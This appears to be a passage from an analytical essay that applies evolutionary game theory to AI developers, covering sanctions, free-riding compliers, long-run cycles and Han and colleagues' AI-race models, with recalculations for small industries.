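With σ = 4, a lone enforcer is ahead of one or two rivals but behind three or more. In an industry of two or three developers, enforcement is therefore never at a disadvantage as it spreads. At β = 1, a lone enforcer's strategy takes over with probability 0.92 against one rival, 0.61 against two and 0.27 against four.

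Small numbers also lower the threshold share. Setting the enforcers' advantage Δ(i) to zero and solving for i/N gives

x* − τ/(N(σ + κ)).

With five developers, the threshold is about 0.29 instead of one third, because no developer is its own rival. At any given share of enforcers, enforcers and unconstrained developers therefore meet each other slightly more often than in an infinite population. Sanctions and their costs both grow by a factor of N/(N − 1), while the alignment tax stays the same. For five developers, this changes the threshold as much as cutting the tax by a fifth would. This helps only modestly, since enforcement still needs a second enforcer before it is worthwhile.

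The factor of N − 1 depends on the assumption that an enforcer has a fixed amount of harm to distribute. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) scales punishments in the same way, because it assumes that a punisher has limited time and energy to divide among its targets. This is plausible for lawsuits or for campaigns against particular companies. It is less plausible for a developer that persuades a legislature to fine every developer that lacks safety constraints, since a law does not get weaker as it covers more companies. If a lone enforcer could impose a loss of s on every rival at once, at a cost that did not rise with the number of rivals, it would get ahead whenever s exceeded τ + κ, whether there were two developers or a hundred.

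### Imitation in a small market

Firms can harm each other in this way without intending to. In a Cournot oligopoly, a few firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. At the Nash equilibrium, firms hold back some output because producing more would lower the price they receive. At the competitive (Walrasian) outcome, each firm ignores its effect on the price and expands until another unit would sell for no more than it costs to make. Vega Redondo (1996) showed in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* that even a small number of firms end up at the competitive outcome if they copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment.

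Suppose that five firms have the same costs and that the profit on each unit equals 60 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 10 units and earns 10 on each, for a total of 100. If one firm raises its output to 12, the profit per unit falls to 8, so that firm earns 96 and the others earn 80. The change costs the firm 4 and each rival 20, which makes it the most profitable firm, and the others copy it. When all five produce 12 units, their profits fall to zero.

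Returning to the lower output is harder. If one firm cuts its output back to 10, the profit per unit rises to 2, and that firm earns 20 while its rivals earn 24. Every firm earns more than before, but the one that cut back earns the least, so nobody copies it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) bases a short proof on this asymmetry. A single suitable experiment can lead firms from any other uniform output to the competitive one, but leading them away from the competitive output takes more than one.

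Suppose an industry has only two or three developers, and they always copy the highest earner. If one tries enforcement, the others will adopt it too, and they won't copy a developer that drops its constraints. With five developers, two must try enforcement at about the same time before the others copy them. Once all five enforce, four must drop their constraints together before enforcement becomes less successful than dropping them.

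Schipper extends the theorem to other games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions. In a contest where players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, such as companies lobbying for a contract, imitators spend N/(N − 1) times as much as they would at the Nash equilibrium. That is 25 percent more with five contestants and 1 percent more with a hundred. When imitators share a resource such as a fishery, each takes as much as if its own catch had no effect on the stock. Buyers in a product market benefit when firms stop holding back, but a fishery needs that restraint to protect the stock. An industry that copies its most successful member may therefore lose the kind of restraint that safety requires.

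The theorem still holds under some changes in how firms learn. In *From walrasian oligopolies to natural monopoly*, Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo (1997) let firms learn from their own experience as well as from others, and any fixed set of two or more firms still ended up pricing at marginal cost. Unequal costs are a more serious problem. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove that with even the slightest difference in costs, firms spend part of the long run at every outcome in which they all act alike. The example with five firms shows why. If one firm can produce each unit for 0.5 less than the others, it earns 25 after cutting its output from 12 to 10, while its rivals earn 24. The others then copy the cut, even though the firm is ahead because of its lower costs. In the paper's laboratory markets, however, firms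 still came close to the competitive outcome.

Differences between AI developers in capital, chips and customers can easily outweigh the spite effect. A lone enforcer among five trails its rivals by only 0.5, so an unrelated advantage of more than 0.5 would lead others to copy it. An unconstrained developer with the same advantage would spread its policy just as well.

### Attacks that have nothing to do with safety

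Nothing in the condition for a lone enforcer refers to safety, except that the enforcer pays the alignment tax. Consider instead a developer that pays no tax and attacks all its rivals, safe or not, by filing baseless lawsuits or sabotaging their suppliers. With the same σ and κ, it gets ahead of unconstrained rivals when

σ > (N − 1)κ.

In the example, the attacker gets ahead in an industry of up to eight developers, whereas a lone enforcer gets ahead only in an industry of two or three. With five developers, the attacker earns −0.5 and its rivals −1, so it leads by as much as a lone enforcer would trail. The spite effect is the same for both, so the whole difference comes from the alignment tax. When relative success is what counts, developers therefore gain from harming rivals, and careless attackers gain more than careful ones. By the same arithmetic, unconstrained developers could sanction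 only safe ones.

Established enforcement offers some protection, but only against attackers without safety constraints. One such attacker among four enforcers earns −4.5, because it suffers the full sanction, while each enforcer earns about −2.1. A developer that bears the alignment tax is immune to sanctions for carelessness, whatever else it does.

That creates a difficulty when motives differ. Suppose one developer sanctions unsafe rivals because it fears an accident, and another does so to gain market share. Both pay the tax, and both impose the same losses on the same rivals at the same cost to themselves. Their payoffs are identical, so any process that depends only on payoffs spreads their policies equally. This may not matter much as long as unsafe rivals remain, since the developer that wants market share sanctions them just as effectively.

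The two policies start to differ once every rival is safe. The sincere enforcer then stops its sanctions, while the other developer still gains by inventing violations and continuing to sanction. In a safe industry of five, a lone developer doing this gets a payoff of −1.5, and each rival gets −2. Its lead over developers that don't attack stays at 0.5 however many of them copy it, so the policy can spread to all five. Each then gets −5.5, compared with −1 if they had all stopped. All five remain safe, but competition has removed the sincere enforcers. How a developer treats a rival that has already complied is therefore better evidence of its motives than how it treats an unsafe one.

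### Relative or absolute gains

One objection is that the spite effect describes animals competing for a fixed number of places but not businesses. A company that only wants to earn as much as possible has no reason to care about being ahead of its rivals. Becoming the only enforcer changes its own payoff from 0 to −1.5, however many rivals it has.

However, developers in these models need not want to be ahead. In Chalub and Souza's formulation of the Moran process, only the ratio of the two types' fitnesses matters, so halving both has no effect. If developers imitate whoever is doing best, which policies spread depends on relative success, even when every developer cares only about its own profit.

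Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, made a similar point against Milton Friedman's conjecture that maximising profit sums up what a firm must do to survive. A firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that reduces its competitors' profits by more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but still more likely to survive than those competitors. A board that wanted its company to survive would therefore reject this policy, even though firms that followed it might be over-represented among the survivors.

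Developers may also care about rank directly. One can describe such a developer as maximising its own payoff minus λ times the average payoff of its rivals, where λ = 0 means caring only about absolute gains and λ = 1 means caring only about the difference. A developer in an unconstrained industry would then choose to become the first enforcer when

λ > (N − 1)(τ + κ)/σ.

In the example, a developer enforces only if λ exceeds 0.375 with two developers and 0.75 with three. With five, λ must exceed 1.5, so even a developer that cared only about the difference would not enforce. An attack without safety constraints requires much less rivalry, since any λ above 0.5 is enough with five developers.

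There is no agreed value of λ for AI companies or states. Armstrong and Huck, in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, include managers' concern for their position relative to their peers among the ways firms depart from the textbook model. For states, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's definition of stability to small groups of neighbouring countries. In their model, countries evolve preferences that lead them to fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept at a Nash equilibrium. This gives a theoretical reason to expect relative concerns among a few states, but it doesn't measure them. The fear of ceding the frontier to China is at least partly a concern about rank, although losing the frontier could also cost American companies a lot in absolute terms.

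The relevant N also depends on whom a player competes with. Patel and colleagues apply their model to local "economic neighbourhoods" as well as to whole populations, and an industry of five might contain two companies that compete mainly with each other. If two states measure themselves only against each other, N is 2, and enforcement brings a relative gain if σ exceeds τ + κ. An attack without safety constraints brings a relative gain if σ exceeds κ.

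A company can often make both relative and absolute gains by harming its rivals, because it picks up some of the business they lose. The example leaves this out. A lone enforcer spends 1.5 to inflict total losses of 4, however many rivals share them. If it picked up more than three eighths of what its rivals lost, it would gain in absolute terms in an industry of any size. In an industry with compliers, though, some of that business would go to them, even though they had paid nothing for the sanctions.

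## Enforcers, compliers and long-run cycles

A lone unconstrained developer takes over an industry of five enforcers in only 0.23 percent of attempts. Enforcers are more vulnerable to a complier, which earns exactly what they do when every rival is safe. Complying without enforcing can therefore spread by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. Once all five developers comply without enforcing, an unconstrained developer avoids the alignment tax, faces no sanctions and earns more than everyone else.

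With three policies available, any state of the industry can eventually be replaced. Enforcement gives way to compliance, compliance gives way to carelessness, and in a small enough industry carelessness gives way to enforcement again. The important measure is the share of time the industry spends in each state.

### Jumps between uniform states

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, found a simple way to calculate this. If developers nearly always copy one another and only rarely explore by trying a policy at random, each experiment dies out or takes over before the next one begins. Everybody therefore follows the same policy nearly all the time, so we can ignore the mixed states and treat the industry as jumping between uniform ones. The chance of a jump from "all use policy A" to "all use policy B" is the chance that somebody tries B, multiplied by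 the fixation probability of a single B among A's.

These jumps form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the industry spends in each state, wherever it started. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that the true long-run shares approach this distribution as exploration becomes rarer. If the exploration rate is μ, two policies are present together for a share of time of order μ, and three for a still smaller share.

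For five developers at β = 1, the six fixation probabilities are as follows.

| Industry at the start | One enforcer takes over | One complier takes over | One unconstrained developer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcers | – | 0.20 | 0.0023 |
| All compliers | 0.20 | – | 0.64 |
| All unconstrained | 0.27 | 0.012 | – |

The two entries of 0.20 equal the neutral benchmark, 1/N. Neither compliers nor unconstrained developers use sanctions, so their payoffs differ by a constant 1, the alignment tax, which determines the entries for these two policies.

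With three policies there is an explicit formula for the stationary distribution. Write E, C and U for the three uniform states and (U→E) for the probability that one enforcer takes over an unconstrained industry. The weight of E is

(U→E)(C→E) + (U→C)(C→E) + (C→U)(U→E).

Each term represents one way for the other two states, C and U, to lead to E. In the first, both lead directly to E. In the second, U goes through C, and in the third, C goes through U. The weight is 0.229 for E, 0.057 for C and 0.129 for U. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the share of time spent in each state. The industry is all enforcers 55 percent of the time, all compliers 14 percent, and all unconstrained developers 31 percent.

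Without compliers, enforcement would last 99 percent of the time. Nearly all the time the industry spends without safety constraints is therefore due to developers being able to free-ride on others' sanctions. The 55 percent figure also depends on β. At β = 5, where a lone enforcer seldom succeeds, the shares become 29 percent enforcers, 5 percent compliers and 66 percent unconstrained.

### Two opposed effects of small numbers

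Repeating the calculation for other industry sizes gives very different results.

| Developers | All enforcers | All compliers | All unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| 5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 10 | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.4% | 94% |
| 100 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | almost 100% |

Enforcement is easier to lose when there are few developers. A single complier eventually replaces all the enforcers with probability 1/5 in an industry of five, but only 1/100 in an industry of a hundred. Suppose that one developer at a time tries one of the two policies not in use, each equally often. An industry of five enforcers then becomes unconstrained after about 16 such attempts on average, usually because compliers replace the enforcers first. An industry of a hundred enforcers takes about 200 attempts.

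Having few developers also makes enforcement far easier to regain. An unconstrained industry of five becomes safe again after about 7 attempts, and an industry of a hundred after roughly 700 billion. This effect is so much larger than the effect on how long enforcement lasts that it decides the outcome. A hundred enforcers would hold out longer than five, but after their first collapse they would in practice never recover.

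The first effect disappears when time is measured in years. If every developer experiments equally often, a hundred developers make twenty times as many attempts as five, but each attempt at compliance is a twentieth as likely to succeed. Drift from enforcers to compliers therefore takes about as long in either industry. The smaller industry still restores enforcement faster, by a factor of several billion.

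Going from five developers to three raises the share of time under enforcement by only two percentage points, even though it more than doubles a lone enforcer's chance of taking over an unconstrained industry. Much of the additional safe time goes to compliers rather than enforcers, because drift is also faster with fewer developers.

Fudenberg and Imhof give an example in which changing only the population size changes which strategy is used most. In a game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, a population of 10 spends 72 percent of its time using the first strategy and 22 percent using the third, while a population of 50 spends 8 percent using the first and 92 percent using the third. A result for a hundred players may therefore not hold for five, even in the same game.

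### Leaving the game

Most research on punishment in finite populations uses about a hundred players, a population size at which luck alone can't bring enforcement back. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that letting players abstain can bring it back.

They modelled groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, playing a public goods game with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Punishers contribute and then impose a fine of 1 on each defector in their group, paying 0.3 per fine. Cooperators contribute without punishing, so they correspond to compliers. Abstainers stay out and receive a fixed income of 1, more than participants earn when all defect (0) but less than when all contribute (2).

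With rare mutations and moderately strong selection, the population spent 72 percent of its time as punishers, 14 percent as cooperators, 9 percent as abstainers and 5 percent as defectors. When Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory, it spent 100 percent of its time as defectors. The compulsory game matches the example more closely, and its outcome is the same as in an industry of a hundred developers.

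The option to abstain lets contributors return after defectors take over. When defectors are common, joining the game is worth less than the fixed income from abstaining, so players leave. Once most have left, the groups that form are small, so a punisher has few defectors to fine and gets back much of its own contribution. Contributing is worthwhile again, and both cooperators and punishers can re-enter. If cooperators take over, defectors soon invade and the cycle repeats, whereas a population of punishers lasts until cooperators drift in. Without punishers, the same cycle leaves the population contributing only 39 percent of the time.

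This result depends on whom punishers fine. In a variation on the model where they fined abstainers as heavily as defectors, punishers' share fell from 72 to 40 percent, because the fines blocked the route by which punishment gets started. In another variation, they also fined cooperators for failing to punish, which made almost no difference. A cooperator's failure to punish is visible only when there is a defector to punish, and punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom present together when mutations are rare.

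It is hard to say what abstaining would mean for a frontier developer. A company could stop training the most advanced models and instead sell products built on other companies' models. For the analogy to hold, its income would have to be independent of what the remaining developers do. The analogy is weakest here, because an accident at the frontier could harm a company that has left.

Suppose in the example that abstaining is worth a, and that safe development benefits everyone equally, including those who abstain. The benefit then cancels out of every comparison. An unconstrained developer among others like it earns 0 apart from the benefit, so it gains by abstaining only if a is above 0. A lone enforcer among abstainers has nobody to sanction and earns −1, so an abstainer gains by returning as an enforcer only if a is below −1. No value of a satisfies both conditions, so payoffs can't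 produce the cycle that Hauert and colleagues describe. They make a similar point about the climate, where they conclude that participation is compulsory and defection widespread.

The cycle could still work for benefits that only active developers receive. If customers trusted frontier AI only when every company at the frontier was careful, developers that had left would miss out on the sales. How much of the value of safety goes only to active developers is an empirical question, but preventing a catastrophe would clearly benefit others too.

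Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, let abstainers affect the players who remain. When abstainers earned 1 and had no such effect, punishers prevailed 86 percent of the time. When each abstainer reduced the public good by 1, that share fell to 13 percent, and abstainers prevailed 85 percent of the time. A developer might have a similar effect if it published its models on leaving and so made it easier for careless rivals to catch up. A helpful effect can be even worse. When abstainers earned 0.5 and each added 1 to the public good, punishment disappeared and defectors prevailed 100 percent of the time, because they also received the benefit and no longer had a reason to leave.

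Five developers need abstaining much less than a hundred do, because luck alone can bring enforcement back.

### Paying for sanctions in advance

Abstaining helps punishment return after a collapse but does not stop compliers from causing the next one. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of paying for sanctions. In peer punishment, which all the models so far have used, each punisher bears the cost of fining free-riders after the event. In pool punishment, players pay into a fund beforehand, as citizens pay for a police force. The paper shows that pool punishment deals better with second-order free-riders.

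Members of a fund must pay even when there is nobody to sanction, so compliers, who don't pay, outearn them in a safe industry too. The advantage of a fund is that its accounts show at once who hasn't contributed, so members can fine non-contributors even when everyone is safe. Under peer punishment, a complier looks exactly like an enforcer until some developer drops its safety constraints.

Suppose each enforcer in the example pays 0.5 into a fund every period, and the sanctions on unconstrained developers stay the same.

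| Arrangement (five developers, β = 1) | All enforcers | All compliers | All unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Fund, no fine for compliers | 31% | 20% | 48% |
| Fund, compliers lose up to 2 | 93% | 2% | 6% |

Without a fine for compliers, the fund does worse than peer punishment. A single complier takes over from the fund's members with probability 0.43, compared with 0.20 under neutral drift. If compliers are fined 2 when all their rivals are members, half the full sanction for carelessness, that probability falls below 0.02 and enforcement becomes very stable. The fund's advantage therefore comes entirely from its power to fine developers that are safe but won't pay into it.

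Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, likewise found that most subjects chose the pool when it also punished second-order free-riders. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) uses a model without punishment of second-order free-riders. It shows that, for some parameter values, random fluctuations help compliers take over even very large populations in which they start as a vanishing share.

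Pool punishment, like peer punishment, emerges only if players can abstain, according to Sigmund's lecture slides on the work. In an industry of five, it can also emerge another way, because a lone developer that pays for sanctions in advance takes over an unconstrained industry with probability 0.26. However, a fund with one member is an odd institution, and the calculation assumes that it can impose the same sanctions as a lone enforcer under peer punishment.

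Exclusion is another remedy for the same problem. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, some players give up part of their payoff to shut free-riders out of the shared benefit, and the remaining members divide what the free-riders would have taken. If the sacrifice is small enough and exclusion is reliable enough, the excluder gains at once, so exclusion can spread even from a single player. Compliers share in the gain, but they sometimes end up in groups where nobody excludes the free-riders. A modest number of free-riders therefore keeps excluders ahead of compliers, the reverse of what happens under costly punishment. This advantage depends on easy detection, and compliers do better than excluders again if excluders must give up payoff to monitor everyone.

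### Who can punish whom

All these results depend on which policies the modeller allows. In the three-policy example, only careful developers can impose sanctions, and only on careless ones, so the example leaves out attacks by unconstrained developers.

García and Traulsen (2025) tested the model of Hauert and colleagues by enlarging its set of strategies. Each player contributes, defects or abstains, and chooses separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and abstainers. This gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, including the four in the original model. If participants can punish one another in any way but abstainers neither punish nor are punished, nine distinct strategies remain. In a population of 100 with groups of five, cooperation under strong selection was as common with these nine as with the original four, but it collapsed with all 24.

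The difference is whether participants can punish abstainers. If they can, abstaining no longer offers a way out of an industry of defectors. Whether abstainers can be punished depends on the situation, so García and Traulsen ask modellers to describe the interaction in enough detail to justify the set of strategies they choose.

They also point out that the original set is biased because it contains more ways to cooperate than to defect. The example has the same bias, since two of its three policies are safe. If payoffs made no difference, the industry would be safe two thirds of the time. With payoffs, it is safe 69 percent of the time. By that measure, the sanctions do almost nothing except make enforcers more common than compliers.

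A fairer test gives unconstrained developers the same options as safe ones. If any developer can sanction unconstrained rivals but none can sanction safe ones, this adds a fourth policy, which is to be unconstrained and sanction unconstrained rivals. If any developer can sanction any rival, there are eight policies, because each policy specifies whether a developer is safe, whether it sanctions safe rivals, and whether it sanctions unconstrained rivals.

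| Possible sanctions (five developers, β = 1) | Policies | Safe by chance alone | Safe with payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developers sanction unconstrained ones | 3 | 67% | 69% |
| Anyone sanctions unconstrained ones | 4 | 50% | 79% |
| Anyone sanctions anyone | 8 | 50% | 27% |

The hypocrites in the second row, careless developers that sanction other careless developers, help safe developers take over. A hypocrite gets ahead of the developers it sanctions, so its policy spreads, but once everybody follows that policy they all sanction one another. Safe developers are exempt from these sanctions, and a single complier takes over a population of hypocrites with probability 0.83.

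The third row has no such exemption. The most common policy is to have no safety constraints and attack everybody. All five developers follow it 43 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the enforcers' policy. This is the spite effect again, which favours careless attackers over careful ones. On these numbers, it matters little who can punish, provided that only careless developers can be punished. A law that fines companies for breaking a safety standard meets this condition if courts apply it accurately, but a price war or a campaign to hire away a rival's engineers can be used against careful developers too.

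### When exploration is common

The calculations so far assume that developers rarely experiment. The method of Fudenberg and Imhof is no longer justified in an industry where new experiments often interrupt earlier ones.

A small industry doesn't need the method, though. Five developers with three policies can be in only 21 states, from five enforcers to five unconstrained developers, and one can write down the probability of moving from each state to every other. Solving the resulting equations gives the stationary distribution at any exploration rate. In *Stochastic evolutionary voluntary public goods game with punishment in a Quasi-birth-and-death process*, Quan, Liu and colleagues (2017) used this approach for 20 players and four strategies, which makes 1,771 states. With very little noise, the population nearly always consisted of all abstainers, all defectors, or a mixture of cooperators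 and punishers with no defectors.

In the example, suppose that a developer revising its policy has a 10 percent chance of switching to one of the other two at random, and otherwise compares itself with a rival at β = 1. On average, 44 percent of developers are then enforcers, 26 percent compliers and 29 percent unconstrained. All five developers have the same policy only 38 percent of the time, so the assumption of long unanimous periods fails. Yet the unconstrained share is close to the 31 percent from the small-mutation method. Frequent exploration mainly lowers the share of enforcers and raises that of compliers. If developers ignored payoffs and chose at random, each policy would average a third of developers.

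In large populations, frequent exploration can change the outcome much more. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) reports that in public goods games with punishment, low exploration rates allow cooperation and punishment only if players can abstain, but moderate rates can sustain high levels of cooperation even when participation is compulsory. The payoffs in the example suggest why. In an unlimited population, compliers outearn unconstrained developers whenever more than a quarter of developers (τ/σ) are enforcers. Exploration constantly produces new enforcers, even when enforcers do badly. If developers chose completely at random, a third would be enforcers, which is above that threshold.

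This mechanism has the same weakness as the three-policy example, because exploration also produces attackers if the model allows them. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2016) conclude that punishment fails to promote cooperation under exploration when players can also punish cooperators.

Long-run behavior depends on how often developers explore and on which changes of policy are easier to try. An enforcer can become a complier by dropping a lawsuit, but an unconstrained developer that wants to become an enforcer must adopt safety constraints and start sanctioning its rivals at the same time. Fudenberg and Imhof show that such differences matter even when all exploration is rare. In their population of 10, making players of one strategy a hundred times less likely to experiment raised that strategy's share from 6 to 87 percent.

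García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found the same sensitivity in the game with abstainers. When they made abstainers more hesitant to join, as cautious players might be, abstaining replaced punishment as the most common behaviour under strong selection in large enough populations. In the example with five developers, if unconstrained developers try enforcement a tenth as often as developers make any other change, enforcement falls from 55 percent of the time to 15 percent, and the industry is unconstrained 80 percent of the time.

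## Punishment in evolutionary models of an AI race

In the example with five developers, the alignment tax is fixed. In a race to a valuable breakthrough, most of the tax is lost speed, so its size depends on what winning is worth and how fast rivals move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled such a race, and later papers by much the same group added punishment, rewards and voluntary pledges. All these models use finite populations and therefore include chance, but they usually have 100 developers who meet in pairs, so their results don't automatically apply to an industry of five.

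### Speed, prize and setbacks

Two developers race to dominate a field of AI. The first to complete W steps of progress wins a prize B, and developers that tie split it. A complier pays a safety cost c in each round and advances one step. An unconstrained developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. In every round the two also share a smaller market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. But an unconstrained developer suffers a setback with probability p_r and then loses everything it has earned.

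With s = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and a setback risk of 0.6, the model's average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Against a complier | Against an unconstrained developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complier earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unconstrained developer earns | 61 | 30.8 |

Nearly all of this comes from the prize. Two compliers finish together and each get B/(2W) = 50 from it. A complier that meets an unconstrained developer always loses the race and keeps only a little market income.

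When the prize is this large, two compliers earn more than two unconstrained developers if 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means that

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether imitation leads developers to safety is a separate matter. Han and colleagues settle it by risk dominance. One policy is risk-dominant over another if a single developer using it is more likely to take over a population using the other than the reverse. In a large population this is the condition a + b > c + d from the discussion of fixation, where those letters stand for the four payoffs in the table, read row by row. An unconstrained developer earns twice as much against a complier as against its own kind, so its two payoffs add up to three shares of (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), while the complier's add up to one share of B/(2W). Safety is therefore risk-dominant when

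p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The paper calls the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where carelessness spreads and earns developers more. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safety spreads and earns them more. In the dilemma zone, between the boundaries, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to carelessness. The paper concludes that when the prize is near, only the dilemma zone needs regulation.

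Reciprocity doesn't shrink the dilemma zone. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the opening round and never catches up, so it loses the prize just as a developer that always complies does. In most other repeated games, one bad round hardly matters.

The lower boundary depends on whose losses the measure of social welfare includes. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that destroy part of a safe rival's earnings, and find both boundaries unchanged, since a safe rival that has lost the race has few earnings to destroy. But they measure social welfare by the average payoff of developers, which excludes losses to the public. If each setback also costs the public h times what a developer earns in a safe industry, the lower boundary becomes (s − 1)/(s + h). With h = 10 it falls from 0.33 to 0.04, and most of the innovation zone becomes part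 of the dilemma zone.

These boundaries apply only when the prize outweighs the income from each round. In a very long race, that income matters more and compliers do much better. The paper argues that some risk-taking may even need encouragement in such races.

### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added enforcers to the race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. An enforcer develops safely. If a rival behaves unsafely, the enforcer slows that rival in the following rounds but also loses some speed itself. It might slow the rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it.

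A sanction that slows the enforcer as much as its target would be too inefficient to help in an ordinary cooperation game, but in the race it works if it is strong enough. When both developers lose at least s in speed, neither ever finishes, so the unconstrained developer earns 0 and the enforcer earns −c. Two developers with the same policy still earn what they did before. The large-population condition then reduces to comparing an all-safe industry with an all-unsafe one, and enforcement is risk-dominant whenever p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

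A sanction that is inefficient in speed can still work because a complier facing an unconstrained rival has already lost the prize, so it has little use for its speed. At a setback risk of 0.6, stopping the race lowers the enforcer's payoff from 0.6 to −1 and the rival's from 61 to 0.

Weaker sanctions help less. If both developers lose a speed of δ, smaller than s, the unconstrained one still wins, but only after r = (W − δ)/(s − δ) rounds. Its prize is then spread over more rounds, and the boundary for enforcement is

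p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With δ = 1, the unconstrained developer takes 198 rounds instead of 67, and the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

Enforcement can be risk-dominant over carelessness and still be rare, because compliers can replace enforcers by drift. Han and colleagues find the same cycle of three policies as in the previous section. The time the industry spends at each stage depends on how quickly enforcement returns. With a hundred developers, a setback risk of 0.6, β = 0.01 and a sanction that stops both parties, a lone enforcer takes over an unconstrained industry in about one in 12,000 attempts, while a lone complier replaces enforcers in one in a hundred. The industry is then unconstrained 99 percent of the time, as calculated by the method of Fudenberg and Imhof, even though enforcement is risk-dominant.

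Efficient sanctions bring enforcement back faster. In the study, unsafe behaviour falls most where a sanction slows the enforcer a little and its target a lot. These are also the sanctions that over-regulate. If a sanction slows the enforcer by 0.3 and its target by 1, the enforcer moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5. At any level of risk, the enforcer then wins the prize and earns about 71 per round, compared with less than 2 for the rival. Enforcement takes over even at a setback risk of only 0.1, where enforcers earn 51 each among themselves and unconstrained developers about 69, so developers end up earning about a quarter less. Whether society also loses depends on the harm to outsiders, which these payoffs omit.

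Rewards avoid this problem. In another version of the model, some safe developers speed up safe rivals by s_β and lose s_α of their own speed. They always do worse than compliers, which receive rewards but give none, so rewarding stays rare. It still helps safety because it can replace carelessness and then be replaced by compliance. Rewarding is risk-dominant over carelessness when p_r exceeds 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s). In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do, except where incentives greatly slow the developer giving them but change the recipient's speed by much more. Since rewards do no damage in the innovation zone, Han and colleagues recommend them when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is known to be high.

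### A hundred developers and a small β

The selection intensity β affects imitation only when multiplied by a difference in payoffs. The study of incentives sets β to 0.01, but the prize alone is worth 100 per round, so selection is not as weak as the small β suggests. A payoff difference of 100 at β = 0.01 affects imitation exactly as much as a difference of 1 at β = 1, the setting in the enforcement example.

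In a population of a hundred, such differences also accumulate over 99 steps. At β = 0.01 and a setback risk of 0.6, a lone unconstrained developer is more than 600 million times as likely to take over an industry of compliers as a lone complier is to take over an unconstrained one. With five developers, the ratio is only 3.3. At this β, chance therefore has almost no effect on the results for a hundred developers but a large effect on those for five. Other papers in the series use larger values, mostly 0.1 in *To regulate or not* and 1 in the study of voluntary pledges.

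### The same race with five developers

The following derivation is new but uses the payoffs of Han and colleagues. It keeps their assumption that developers meet in pairs but reduces the population from a hundred to N.

The condition a + b > c + d is exact only in the limit of a large population. Under pairwise comparison, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends on the sum of the payoff advantages Δ(i) over all mixed states, from one complier to N − 1. Adding these up gives the condition for safety to be risk-dominant in a population of any size:

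(N − 2)a + Nb > Nc + (N − 2)d.

It holds at every selection intensity, because β changes the size of the ratio but not which policy it favours. For a large prize, b is negligible, and the condition becomes

p_r > 1 − (N − 2)/(s(3N − 2)).

With s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78 for a hundred developers, 0.81 for ten, 0.85 for five and 0.90 for three. With two developers it reaches 1, so no risk short of certain failure is enough. The dilemma zone is therefore wider when there are fewer developers.

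The reason is again that no developer is its own rival. If three of five developers are compliers, each complier has two compliers among its four rivals, while each unconstrained developer has three. Averaged over the mixed states, a complier meets other compliers in 3/8 of its races, and an unconstrained developer meets compliers in 5/8. In a large population both shares are one half. Both types do best against a complier, so having few developers helps the unconstrained ones.

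This is the spite effect, but in the race it works against safety, because the unconstrained developer does the harm by taking the prize from one that complies.

If the model includes a sanction that slows the enforcer and its target by the same amount, δ, the 2W/r term in the boundary is multiplied by N/(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. With five developers, this factor is 5/3.

| Speed lost by each side | Boundary, many developers | Boundary, five developers |
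|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sanction) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 or more (both stop) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The difference between the columns disappears when the sanction stops both sides. Population size matters only because developers meet others with the opposite policy more often than others with their own. Once those meetings earn both sides practically nothing, their frequency no longer matters, and the condition reduces to (N − 2)a > (N − 2)d, where N − 2 cancels for any N above 2. A small industry therefore makes weak sanctions less effective but doesn't move the boundary for the strongest ones. The actual payoffs include the safety cost c, which shifts the last row slightly, to 0.35 for many developers and 0.36 for five.

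The same correction applies to rewards. If a reward adds 3 to a safe rival's speed and reduces the giver's by 1.5, the boundary is 0.44 in a large population and 0.62 in a population of five.

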